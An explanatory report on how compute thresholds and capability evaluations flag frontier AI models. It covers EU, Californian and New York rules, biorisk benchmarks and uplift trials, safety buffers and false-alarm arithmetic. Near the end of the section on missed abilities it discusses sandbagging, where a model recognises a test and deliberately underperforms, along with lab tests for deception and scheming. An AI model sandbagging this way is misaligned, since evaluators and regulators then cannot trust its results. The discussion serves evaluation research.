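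The counts are also uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. When Epoch AI lacks the details, it often estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. It considers its most confident estimates accurate within a factor of three, and its speculative ones only within a factor of thirty. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, one of the two models listed above the higher limit, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate is speculative, so the model may actually fall below the limit.

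Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one model. Epoch's projection treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every released variant separately would get a higher number from the same training runs.

### What the laws require above the limit

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, any general-purpose model above the training-compute limit is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission is not persuaded.

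The classification brings extra duties, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists as model evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company can use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without taking on a provider's duties.

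The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit. Under *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

These rules are in force, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that it left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluation.

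Developers may also be able to avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model off the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, so it is open to interpretation whether the duties would have applied to them, however much compute OpenAI had used.

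California and New York set the limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and add a revenue condition. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, every developer that trains a model above the limit has duties such as publishing a transparency report when it releases the model. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

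Neither state lets a developer argue that a model above the limit is harmless. The revenue condition does exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties, whatever their models can do. A start-up could spend investors' money on a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and avoid those duties until its revenue was high enough to meet the condition, though its model would be as dangerous as the same model from a large company.

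The state laws also cover more of the training process than the EU's. According to 虎嗅网, SB 53 includes the compute used to retrain a model when applying its threshold, and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, lists development among the activities that trigger regulation. The main disclosure duties still begin at release. The laws address earlier stages indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual external audits.

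### Large models that are no longer exceptional

The EU's compute threshold approximates a standard that changes as models advance. The European Commission explains that the Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it is among the most advanced models at the time or has an equivalent impact. A model can therefore stay above 10²⁵ FLOP permanently, even after newer models far surpass it. If its impact is no longer comparable with theirs, classifying it as a systemic risk is a mistake by the Act's own standard. The number of such mistakes should grow as models age.

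Epoch's list, which is a rough guide, included 33 models by mid-2025. Of the 25 with a numerical compute estimate, only six are within a factor of ten of Grok 4. The other 19 include Inflection-2 and Mistral Large, which are at or barely above the EU's threshold.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run would exclude many of these models, but it would also miss some important ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the strongest models of early 2025. Epoch's central estimate of its training compute is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Grok-3, which came out in the same month. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would probably have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day of its release.

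A more basic objection to a relative limit is that a model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so after a competitor trains a model ten times larger. A relative limit therefore suits a law aimed at the newest and least understood models much better than one aimed at a fixed level of danger. It is also harder to comply with, because a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, and many rivals keep that secret.

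Regulators could instead review a fixed limit regularly. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular review periods for the EU's limit, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the limit, and California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Unlike an automatic formula based on the largest training run, a review can take account of test results for models near the limit.

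### Smaller models that slip under

Compute predicts ability only loosely, and the errors near the limit are large enough to put models on the wrong side of it. Epoch checked its method by using benchmark scores alone to estimate the training compute of models for which it knew the true figure. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's limit, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it.

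The company Inflection reported training Inflection-2 with 10²⁵ FLOP and said that the stronger Inflection-2.5 needed only 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the stronger model below the limit and the weaker one right on it. Epoch doubts the lower figure and lists both models at 10²⁵ FLOP.

More compute does not guarantee a better model among the largest models either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite its record training run, was not judged markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made.

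LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names three developments that undermine the compute threshold. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, giving it some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, can greatly improve skills such as coding and mathematics. Its compute still counts as training, but it can add more ability per operation than making the model bigger.

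Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. None of the laws that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares imposes a duty based on this use of compute. A user with enough money could therefore get much better answers from a model below the limit than its training compute suggests.

A compute threshold can miss specialised models. ESM3, which generates proteins, used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because it takes in and produces a specialised type of data. If that is right, the Act can cover models below the threshold, but someone first has to notice them and argue for designating them.

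The Commission could also add criteria that don't depend on compute. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes reach, meaning how widely people use a model. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the researchers acknowledge that this could bring more providers under regulation. A reach criterion would probably catch popular models below the current compute threshold, but it would miss a protein model with a few thousand expert users.

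*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that regulators rely on the compute figures developers report and have no independent technical way to verify them. Some models might therefore avoid the threshold. A developer could also split its training across reporting boundaries so that no single report exceeds the threshold.

### A cheap filter is supposed to catch too much

Defenders of compute limits can accept most of this criticism. An easy-to-apply filter is meant to catch more models than necessary, and a closer test is then used to decide which ones need safeguards. *Beyond Training* takes roughly this view, calling compute limits a useful pre-screen but not a way to govern models after training. On this view, if 165 models exceeded the limit, all of them would be worth checking, and the filter would not have failed even if most turned out to be harmless.

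Whether a compute threshold can be defended as a first filter depends on what the law does with the models it catches. California comes fairly close to the ideal, in which a closer test follows. Large developers whose models cross 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a framework, and its capability thresholds can serve as that test. Crossing the line doesn't itself label a model dangerous. The EU's presumption works less like a filter, because evaluation is only one of the duties that follow from the classification. A provider whose model tests as harmless must still report incidents and meet the cybersecurity requirements, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

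The extra burden is smaller than one might expect from the number of models, because many of them come from the same companies. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company that has set up incident reporting for one model can reuse much of that system for the next. Regulators save less work, since each new model may need its own review. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity to enforce their rules.

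When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses it, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. Raising the threshold to keep the number of flagged models manageable makes this worse, because efficient smaller models drop out first. The EU can partly address the problem by designating individual models, a power that the EU AI Act describes as a complement to the threshold. A regulator that wants to raise its threshold therefore needs another way to find capable small models, such as testing a sample of those below it.

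## How does a test result become a flag?

A developer turns a test result into a flag by comparing the score with a cut-off and judging what the comparison means. In biology, the usual cut-off is the score above which the developer can no longer show that a model is safe, so a model can exceed it without anyone having shown that it is dangerous.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes each step between a threat scenario and a decision. The lab, a Chinese research institute, tested 18 models from seven developers in mid-2025. For biology, it considered attackers ranging from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of researchers. It also considered six stages of an attack, from the first idea to amplifying the harm after a release.

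The lab then chose abilities it could measure. Experts had suggested that scientific knowledge and help with troubleshooting laboratory work could give attackers moderate to significant uplift. The lab left out autonomous biological research because no standard test for it existed. An evaluation can therefore miss an important ability because nobody has built a test for it.

The lab tested troubleshooting with two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In BioLP-Bench, a model reads a laboratory procedure and must find a planted mistake that would make the procedure fail. In ProtocolQA, the model gets a list of changes and picks the one that would fix a failed experiment.

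Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They can write better prompts, supply tools, or allow more attempts and more time to reason. The Shanghai lab put no limit on how long reasoning models could think, but it gave them no tools and didn't try the prompting techniques a determined attacker might use.

The lab set its cut-off at 41.3 per cent, the average of human experts' error rates on BioLP-Bench (61.6 per cent) and ProtocolQA (21 per cent). A model with a lower average error rate crosses what the lab calls a yellow line, beyond which the lab recommends stronger safeguards and a controlled release. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest, with an average of about 45 per cent. It beat the experts on BioLP-Bench but not on ProtocolQA.

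By these averages, no model crossed the threshold, but the lab did not clear the models. It thought some might already exceed the threshold with better elicitation.

A percentage cut-off also depends on how testers count successes. Anthropic set a warning line for Claude 3 Opus at 50 per cent on five autonomy tasks, according to a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Under that rule, a model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts at a task has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it, compared with 10 per cent if testers grade a single attempt.

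### What each kind of test can show

Developers use four main kinds of test for biological risk, which differ in how closely they resemble the threat. A low score usually supports a firmer conclusion than a high one.

| Kind of test | What testers do | What a low score supports | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | Ask fixed questions and grade the answers automatically | The model lacks knowledge that an attacker would need | The model has the knowledge, though it may not help anyone use it |
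| Long-form task | Have the model write, repair or carry out a procedure | The model cannot do this step | The model can do this step, at least on paper |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists probe the model and rate its answers | Even people who know what to ask get little help | A skilled user gets good answers, but a novice might not |
| Uplift trial | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | The model adds little for these people on this task | The model helps with this task, which may be far from a whole weapon |

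The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 1,273 questions on biology. Its expert baseline of 60.5 per cent comes from only two specialists, who answered without outside resources. A specialist with a search engine would presumably do better, so a model that beats 60.5 per cent may add nothing to what an attacker can look up. Shanghai AI Lab itself cites studies in which several models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet, although GPT-4 could answer 60 to 75 per cent of WMDP questions.

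The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to test practical know-how that virologists rarely write down. A model must troubleshoot a laboratory problem, often using an image. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

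The experts' average is low partly because of the test's format. A respondent must select every correct statement on a list and no incorrect one, so an expert who knows most of the answer still gets no credit. With five statements, for example, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai points out that the VCT covers only single questions and answers. It therefore leaves out the repeated exchanges that worried Anthropic's specialists most. A high VCT score is evidence that a model has rare expertise, but it doesn't show whether a novice could draw on that expertise for months.

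Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. The Frontier Model Forum considers them well suited to showing whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot procedures, and recommends red-teaming to test whether the model can generate or assess ideas for a weapon. But the results of uplift trials depend heavily on the task. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review several. In an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A trial in a physical laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant improvement in how well novices could complete the tasks.

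Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, since the studies measured different things, but they think the overall pattern is clear. Models help much more with digital work than with physical work. A developer that relies on a written trial may therefore flag a model for help that would not get an attacker through the laboratory stage.

### Ruling danger out

A rule-out test is an easy test on which a low score shows that a model is safe, but a high score doesn't show that it is dangerous. Anthropic planned such a test for AI research in version 2.2 of its policy. If a model couldn't carry out a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours, Anthropic would conclude that it couldn't automate a researcher's job either. If the model could do the tasks, Anthropic would begin testing for the research threshold itself.

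Rule-out tests stop working as models improve. Suppose 10 of 100 models could help a novice build a weapon. All 10 pass a biology quiz, and so do 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Two years later, every harmless model passes too, so the quiz no longer rules any out.

| | Early | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless models that pass | 30 | 90 |
| Models the quiz clears | 60 | 0 |
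| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 25% | 10% |

The quiz is now saturated, meaning almost every model does so well that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Passing it therefore leaves a model's chance of being dangerous at 10 per cent, the same as before the test.

Whether these models are flagged depends on the burden of proof. If the developer flags every model it can't clear, flags rise from 40 to 100 and mistaken flags from 30 to 90, although the number of dangerous models is still 10. If it flags only models it has shown to be dangerous, the quiz produces no flags in either year, and the developer misses all 10 dangerous models unless it has a better test.

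In unclear cases, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safe, even with unsurprising improvements that users could make after training. When a model saturates a benchmark, the benchmark no longer provides evidence of safety, which leads to a flag under this rule. Ho and Berg think this is part of the reason Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4.

### A margin below the danger level

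A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said staff often worked with a yellow line, above which they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and a red line, above which a model would definitely have it. The company would add safeguards at the yellow line, and the distance between the two lines is the safety buffer.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy measured its sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) says that Anthropic tested a model once it reached four times the compute of the last model tested. If a model scores just below the cut-off, danger should begin at six times its effective compute. Anthropic would test again at four times, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover mistakes and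 late improvements.

To apply such a buffer, testers must convert it into a score. Suppose dangerous models score at least 80 per cent on a test, and a sixfold increase in effective compute typically adds 15 points. The cut-off should then be 65 per cent. If testers don't know how quickly scores rise with compute, or what score a dangerous model would get, they cannot tell whether that cut-off gives a sixfold buffer, a twofold one or none. This is why it matters that Anthropic, by its own admission, did not design its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

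A buffer also produces early flags, even when tests are perfect. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, sixfold growth would take about half a year, since two sixfold increases make a 36-fold increase. A developer with a sixfold buffer would therefore start flagging models about six months before any of them became dangerous. All the flags in that period would be false positives, though the developer would have intended them.

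### What Epoch AI found in mid-2025

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not said whether they had run any. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

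The public benchmarks were mostly saturated. Of the three that developers used most, Ho and Berg thought only the VCT still had room for models to score higher. They also rated it the most informative, because ProtocolQA's planted errors may not resemble real ones and an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

Anthropic had called the VCT saturated as well, because its models exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg considered this a mistake, since the best score was still below 50 per cent. The disagreement matters less than it seems. Testers could still use the VCT to compare models, since none had mastered it, but they could no longer use it to clear the leading ones, because that requires a score well below the experts'.

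For the other tests, Ho and Berg often couldn't tell what the developers had measured. Their main example is Anthropic's text-based trial on acquiring bioweapons. Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and the cut-off for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be 125 per cent. No model could reach that if the scale stops at 100, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could go higher.

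Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" figure of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this is the gain divided by the assisted score, since (125 − 25) ÷ 125 is 0.8. If so, the second figure still implies an impossible score of 125 per cent. Any cut-off defined as a ratio also depends on how well the comparison group does. If the internet users had scored 10 per cent, a model would have needed only 50 per cent.

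However, Ho and Berg could raise this question only because Anthropic had published a cut-off. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none for individual tests. Developers have some reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but that doesn't explain why they leave out the range of a score or how hard they tried to get the model to perform well. Ho and Berg also note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work.

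Some people doubt that language models add much biological risk because the work requires physical skills that people learn only by practice. Others point to the cost and visibility of a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that the tests barely covered either of these main objections. They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in flagging Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and gave no good grounds for dismissing it.

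### Which tests still help in 2026

Multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge can no longer clear a leading model. By July 2025, every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested had beaten the expert baseline on the WMDP test, including one with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A low score can still clear a model, but few of the models people worry about now score low.

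The VCT remains useful for comparisons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta used it, among other tests, to decide whether to release the weights of a coding model. The model did no better in biology than three openly available models, so Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add risk. This kind of argument needs no expert baseline or cut-off, but it assumes that the models already available are an acceptable standard, which leaves it open to the gradual drift described earlier.

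SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives models tools and has them complete biological tasks on a computer. According to Chan and colleagues, every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. In three experiments, researchers also ran scripts from an OpenAI model on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A high score on ABC-Bench is better evidence of ability than a high score on a quiz, because researchers checked part of the work in a laboratory. But the test can't show that an agent is safe if that agent outperforms the experts.

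Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns physical work, so laboratory trials with novices are the most informative tests left. These trials are expensive and slow, and Ho and Berg warn that their results could mislead. They could overstate the danger, because a substitute task in a well-equipped laboratory may be much easier than building a weapon from nothing. They could also understate it, because real attackers might have more time and determination than volunteers.

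### Two reviews with opposite results

Most models crossed Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line on its test of biological knowledge. Amazon found that its model Nova Premier had some of the abilities a weapon-maker would need, but still cleared it. The outcomes differed largely because the two organizations set their thresholds differently and required a test to prove different things.

The Shanghai lab's knowledge cut-off is a safety score of 55 per cent, and a model that scores lower is over the line. The score is the average of four numbers. Two are error rates, on WMDP and on a test of whether the model can recognise toxic proteins. The other two are the shares of dangerous requests that the model refuses in two further tests. The lab assumed an expert who gets 39.5 per cent of WMDP and 20 per cent of the protein questions wrong, and it wanted models to refuse at least 80 per cent of the requests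 in each set:

(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) ÷ 4 ≈ 55

By the lab's published scores, 16 of the 18 models fall below 55 in every setting tested. Because half of the score measures refusals, the cut-off is partly a test of safeguards. Four of the models illustrate this:

| Model | WMDP errors | Protein errors | Refusals, first set | Refusals, second set | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 52.0 | 100 | 74.0 | 63.6 |
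| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 | 27.8 | 93.6 | 87.7 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 12.9 | 13.3 | 89.9 | 95.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.5 | 35.1 | 64.0 | 12.9 | 34.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small models with similar WMDP results, but only one of them is flagged. Differences in refusals account for more than four-fifths of the gap between their safety scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused well over the required 80 per cent in both sets but was still flagged because its score for hazardous knowledge was too high.

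A model that answered at random would get about 75 per cent of WMDP wrong, and about half of the protein questions if they are yes-or-no. If it never refused a request, its safety score would be about 31, and it would be flagged despite having no knowledge of biology. A model that answered all of these questions correctly and refused every dangerous request would score 50 and also be flagged.

A mixed score like this may be a reasonable way to decide whether a product needs better safeguards, but it is a poor measure of dangerous capability. The lab called the line a preliminary reference, said only that it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and asked for more detailed study of the threats.

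Amazon's threshold is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and if that help is materially better than what public tools provide. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model answered 84 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, far above the expert baseline. Amazon treated this score as typical of frontier models and went on to other evidence.

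An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave Nova Premier 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. The model refused 17 per cent, partly deflected 18 per cent and directly answered the other 65 per cent, or 78 prompts. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as requests it should definitely not answer. Three specialists rated the direct answers at 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold, and Amazon declared the model safe to release.

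This conclusion follows from the wording of the threshold, because accurate answers to single prompts cannot show that a novice could reliably build and use a weapon. Hardly any result of this exercise could therefore have shown that Nova Premier had crossed the threshold. Under the burden of proof in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the same finding would have counted against the model, because an ability that a weapon-maker needs is a reason to doubt that the model is far below the threshold.

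The better argument for clearing Nova Premier is its weak performance on laboratory procedures. It solved 23 per cent of BioLP-Bench and 48 per cent of ProtocolQA, compared with 38.4 and 79 per cent for experts. Its average error rate of 64.5 per cent is well on the safe side of the Shanghai lab's troubleshooting threshold. But it would probably have failed the lab's other biological threshold, which covers knowledge. Nova Premier refused or deflected 35 per cent of Nemesys's requests. If it had also refused only 35 per cent of the Shanghai requests, its safety score would have been below 55 whatever it scored on proteins.

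### When testers miss an ability

Low scores are good evidence of safety only if testers have brought out what the model can do. Small changes in the setup can change scores a lot. In the Shanghai tests, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 29.6 per cent on ProtocolQA with its reasoning mode off and 52.8 per cent with it on. A developer that tested the model only with reasoning off would have badly underestimated what users could get from it.

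Other results from the same tests are doubtful measures of ability. On questions about scientific literature, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2 per cent, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 18.6 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.1 per cent. The benchmark's designers meant models to use external tools on these questions, but the lab supplied none. The scores may differ mainly because some models guessed more often than others.

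Ho and Berg found LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, largely saturated in June 2025, but none of the models the Shanghai lab tested reached the expert baseline on any part of LAB-Bench it used. Missing tools may also help explain this difference. The models differed too, since the lab did not test o3 or Claude Opus 4.

Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from testers. In one of Amazon's hacking exercises, Nova Premier outlined an attack, but content filters stopped the model before it wrote the code. Krishna and colleagues think that many of the model's failures on harder exercises reflect its safety training more than a lack of technical knowledge. Someone who stole the weights or found a way around the filters might therefore get more out of the model than Amazon's testers did.

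Meta put more effort into eliciting its coding model's capabilities. It tried a range of instructions, kept whichever gave the best result in each area and allowed long answers. It did not retrain the model to remove its safety training, because it assumed an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. But anyone can download the model's weights, so one expert could do the retraining and share the result with others. Meta says it intends to explore tests of retrained models in future.

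A safety buffer gives some protection against weak elicitation. The Anthropic employee who explained the yellow line acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but argued that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed its models over the thresholds, because they were so far below them. Anthropic's older policy also covered released models that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would stop offering such a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary, but this depended on the buffer being reliable.

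A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, a form of sandbagging. The Shanghai lab tested for sandbagging as part of its work on deception and scheming. Across those tests and its self-replication tests, it found most models in the safe zone and several reasoning models over the yellow line. These results do not show that any model concealed biological knowledge, and the models' high WMDP scores give no sign of it.

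Sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it knows, would be most damaging to rule-out tests, because testers who use them take a low score to mean low ability. A high score is much harder to fake, because a model can't display knowledge it lacks unless the answers were in its training data.

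## How quickly do mistaken flags grow as criteria are added?

If one positive test is enough to flag a model, mistaken flags at first grow almost in proportion to the number of tests, then more slowly. Five independent tests that each flag 10 per cent of harmless models would together flag 41 per cent of them. Whether that is too many depends mainly on how many models are dangerous and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one.

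### Four rates

In an invented example, 4 of 40 frontier models are dangerous, each in a single domain such as biology or hacking, and the other 36 are harmless. A developer has one test that covers every domain. It flags 90 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10 per cent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On average, the developer will flag 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 3.6 of the 36 harmless ones.

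The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous, here 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 50 per cent. It is easy to hear "10 per cent false alarms" and conclude that 10 per cent of the flags are mistaken, but half of them are, because there are nine times as many harmless models as dangerous ones. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and a for the false-alarm rate:

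precision = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × a)

Nobody knows the error rates of AI danger tests, because it rarely becomes clear whether a flagged model was dangerous. Doctors can measure error rates for cancer tests, because most cancers eventually become apparent. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large English trial of one blood test for many cancers. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the test. It gave a false alarm to only 0.45 per cent of people without cancer, but only 52 per cent of positive results were correct, because only about 1.5 per cent of the people tested were diagnosed with cancer within the following year. Precision, the share of positive results that were correct, fell from 58 to 46 per cent over three annual rounds. The base rate and the false-alarm rate barely changed, but sensitivity,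 the share of cancers the test detected, fell from 37 to 27 per cent.

### Any one of five tests

A harmless model has a chance of 1 − a of getting through one test without a false alarm. If the tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on another no more likely, its chance of getting through k tests is (1 − a) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one test flags it is therefore:

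1 − (1 − a)^k

Suppose the developer in the example replaces its single test with five domain tests, each with the same 90 per cent sensitivity and 10 per cent false-alarm rate. Each harmless model now has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being flagged, which gives 14.7 mistaken flags. The developer misses a dangerous model only if the test for that model's domain fails to detect it and none of the other four raises a false alarm, which has a 6.6 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.9⁴). It therefore flags 3.7 of the 4 dangerous models. Precision falls from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent.

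Even the small gain in correct flags, from 3.6 to 3.7, is due to luck, because it comes from models that are dangerous in one domain but flagged by mistake in another. Adding safeguards against hacking to a model that is actually dangerous in biology may not make anyone safer.

If the tests have different false-alarm rates, the developer can still find the chance of at least one false alarm by multiplying together each test's chance of raising none and subtracting the result from 1. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, did this for the screening that US guidelines recommend for eleven diseases. They estimate that 85.5 per cent of healthy women and 38.9 per cent of healthy men would get at least one false positive in a lifetime. The figure is 74.2 per cent for men who also choose routine prostate tests, because they repeatedly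 take a test with a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate also add up over repeated tests. According to *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, a test with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, taken every two years from age 50, gives about 18 per cent of people a false positive by age 74. At a 5 per cent rate, about 40 per cent of people get one. False alarms accumulate similarly when developers test every new version of a model, unless the same harmless trait sets off the same alarm each time.

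The formula fits AI models best across domains, because crossing a threshold in one domain is enough to flag a model. It fits less well within a domain, where developers usually weigh the results together.

### Adding one domain at a time

The fall from 50 to 20 per cent makes wider criteria look worse than they often are, because the single test in that comparison already covered every domain. Developers seldom have such a test, and they usually widen their criteria by adding a test for a danger they had not tested for.

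Suppose each of the first four domains contains one of the four dangerous models, and the fifth contains none. The developer starts with a test for the first domain and adds tests for the others one by one.

| Domain tests | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 24% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 24% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 12.4 | 23% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 20% |

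Mistaken flags more than triple over the first four tests, but precision hardly changes because each new test also flags a dangerous model that the developer would probably have missed. The fifth test adds 2.4 mistaken flags and almost no correct ones. That is fewer mistaken flags than the 3.6 from the first test, but only because earlier tests had already flagged some of the same harmless models.

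The number of criteria is therefore a poor guide to whether a framework is too wide. A better guide is whether any current model is dangerous in the domain that a new criterion covers. If a developer adds a test years before any model could be dangerous in that domain, any flags the test raises in those years will be mistaken.

### When tests make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. At the other extreme, if every test raised false alarms on the same harmless models, the false-alarm rate would stay at 10 per cent however many tests the developer added, and there would be 3.6 mistaken flags.

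Real tests probably fall between the two. A model that reads carefully and reasons well tends to score highly on both biology questions and hacking exercises, whether or not it could help an attacker, so several tests will often flag the same harmless models. But some errors affect only one test, such as a badly chosen cut-off or a question set whose answers were in a model's training data.

Studies of ordinary benchmarks give some idea of how much tests overlap. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single underlying factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations between pairs of benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*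 (2025) cites an analysis that also found a second factor, which separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

If the scores of harmless models follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.56 between each pair of tests, the chance that at least one of the five tests flags a harmless model is about 28 per cent, or roughly 10 mistaken flags in the example. With a correlation of 0.73, the chance is about 23 per cent, or roughly 8 mistaken flags. Independent tests would produce 14.7. Even when the tests are strongly correlated, using all five would more than double the false-alarm rate of a single test.

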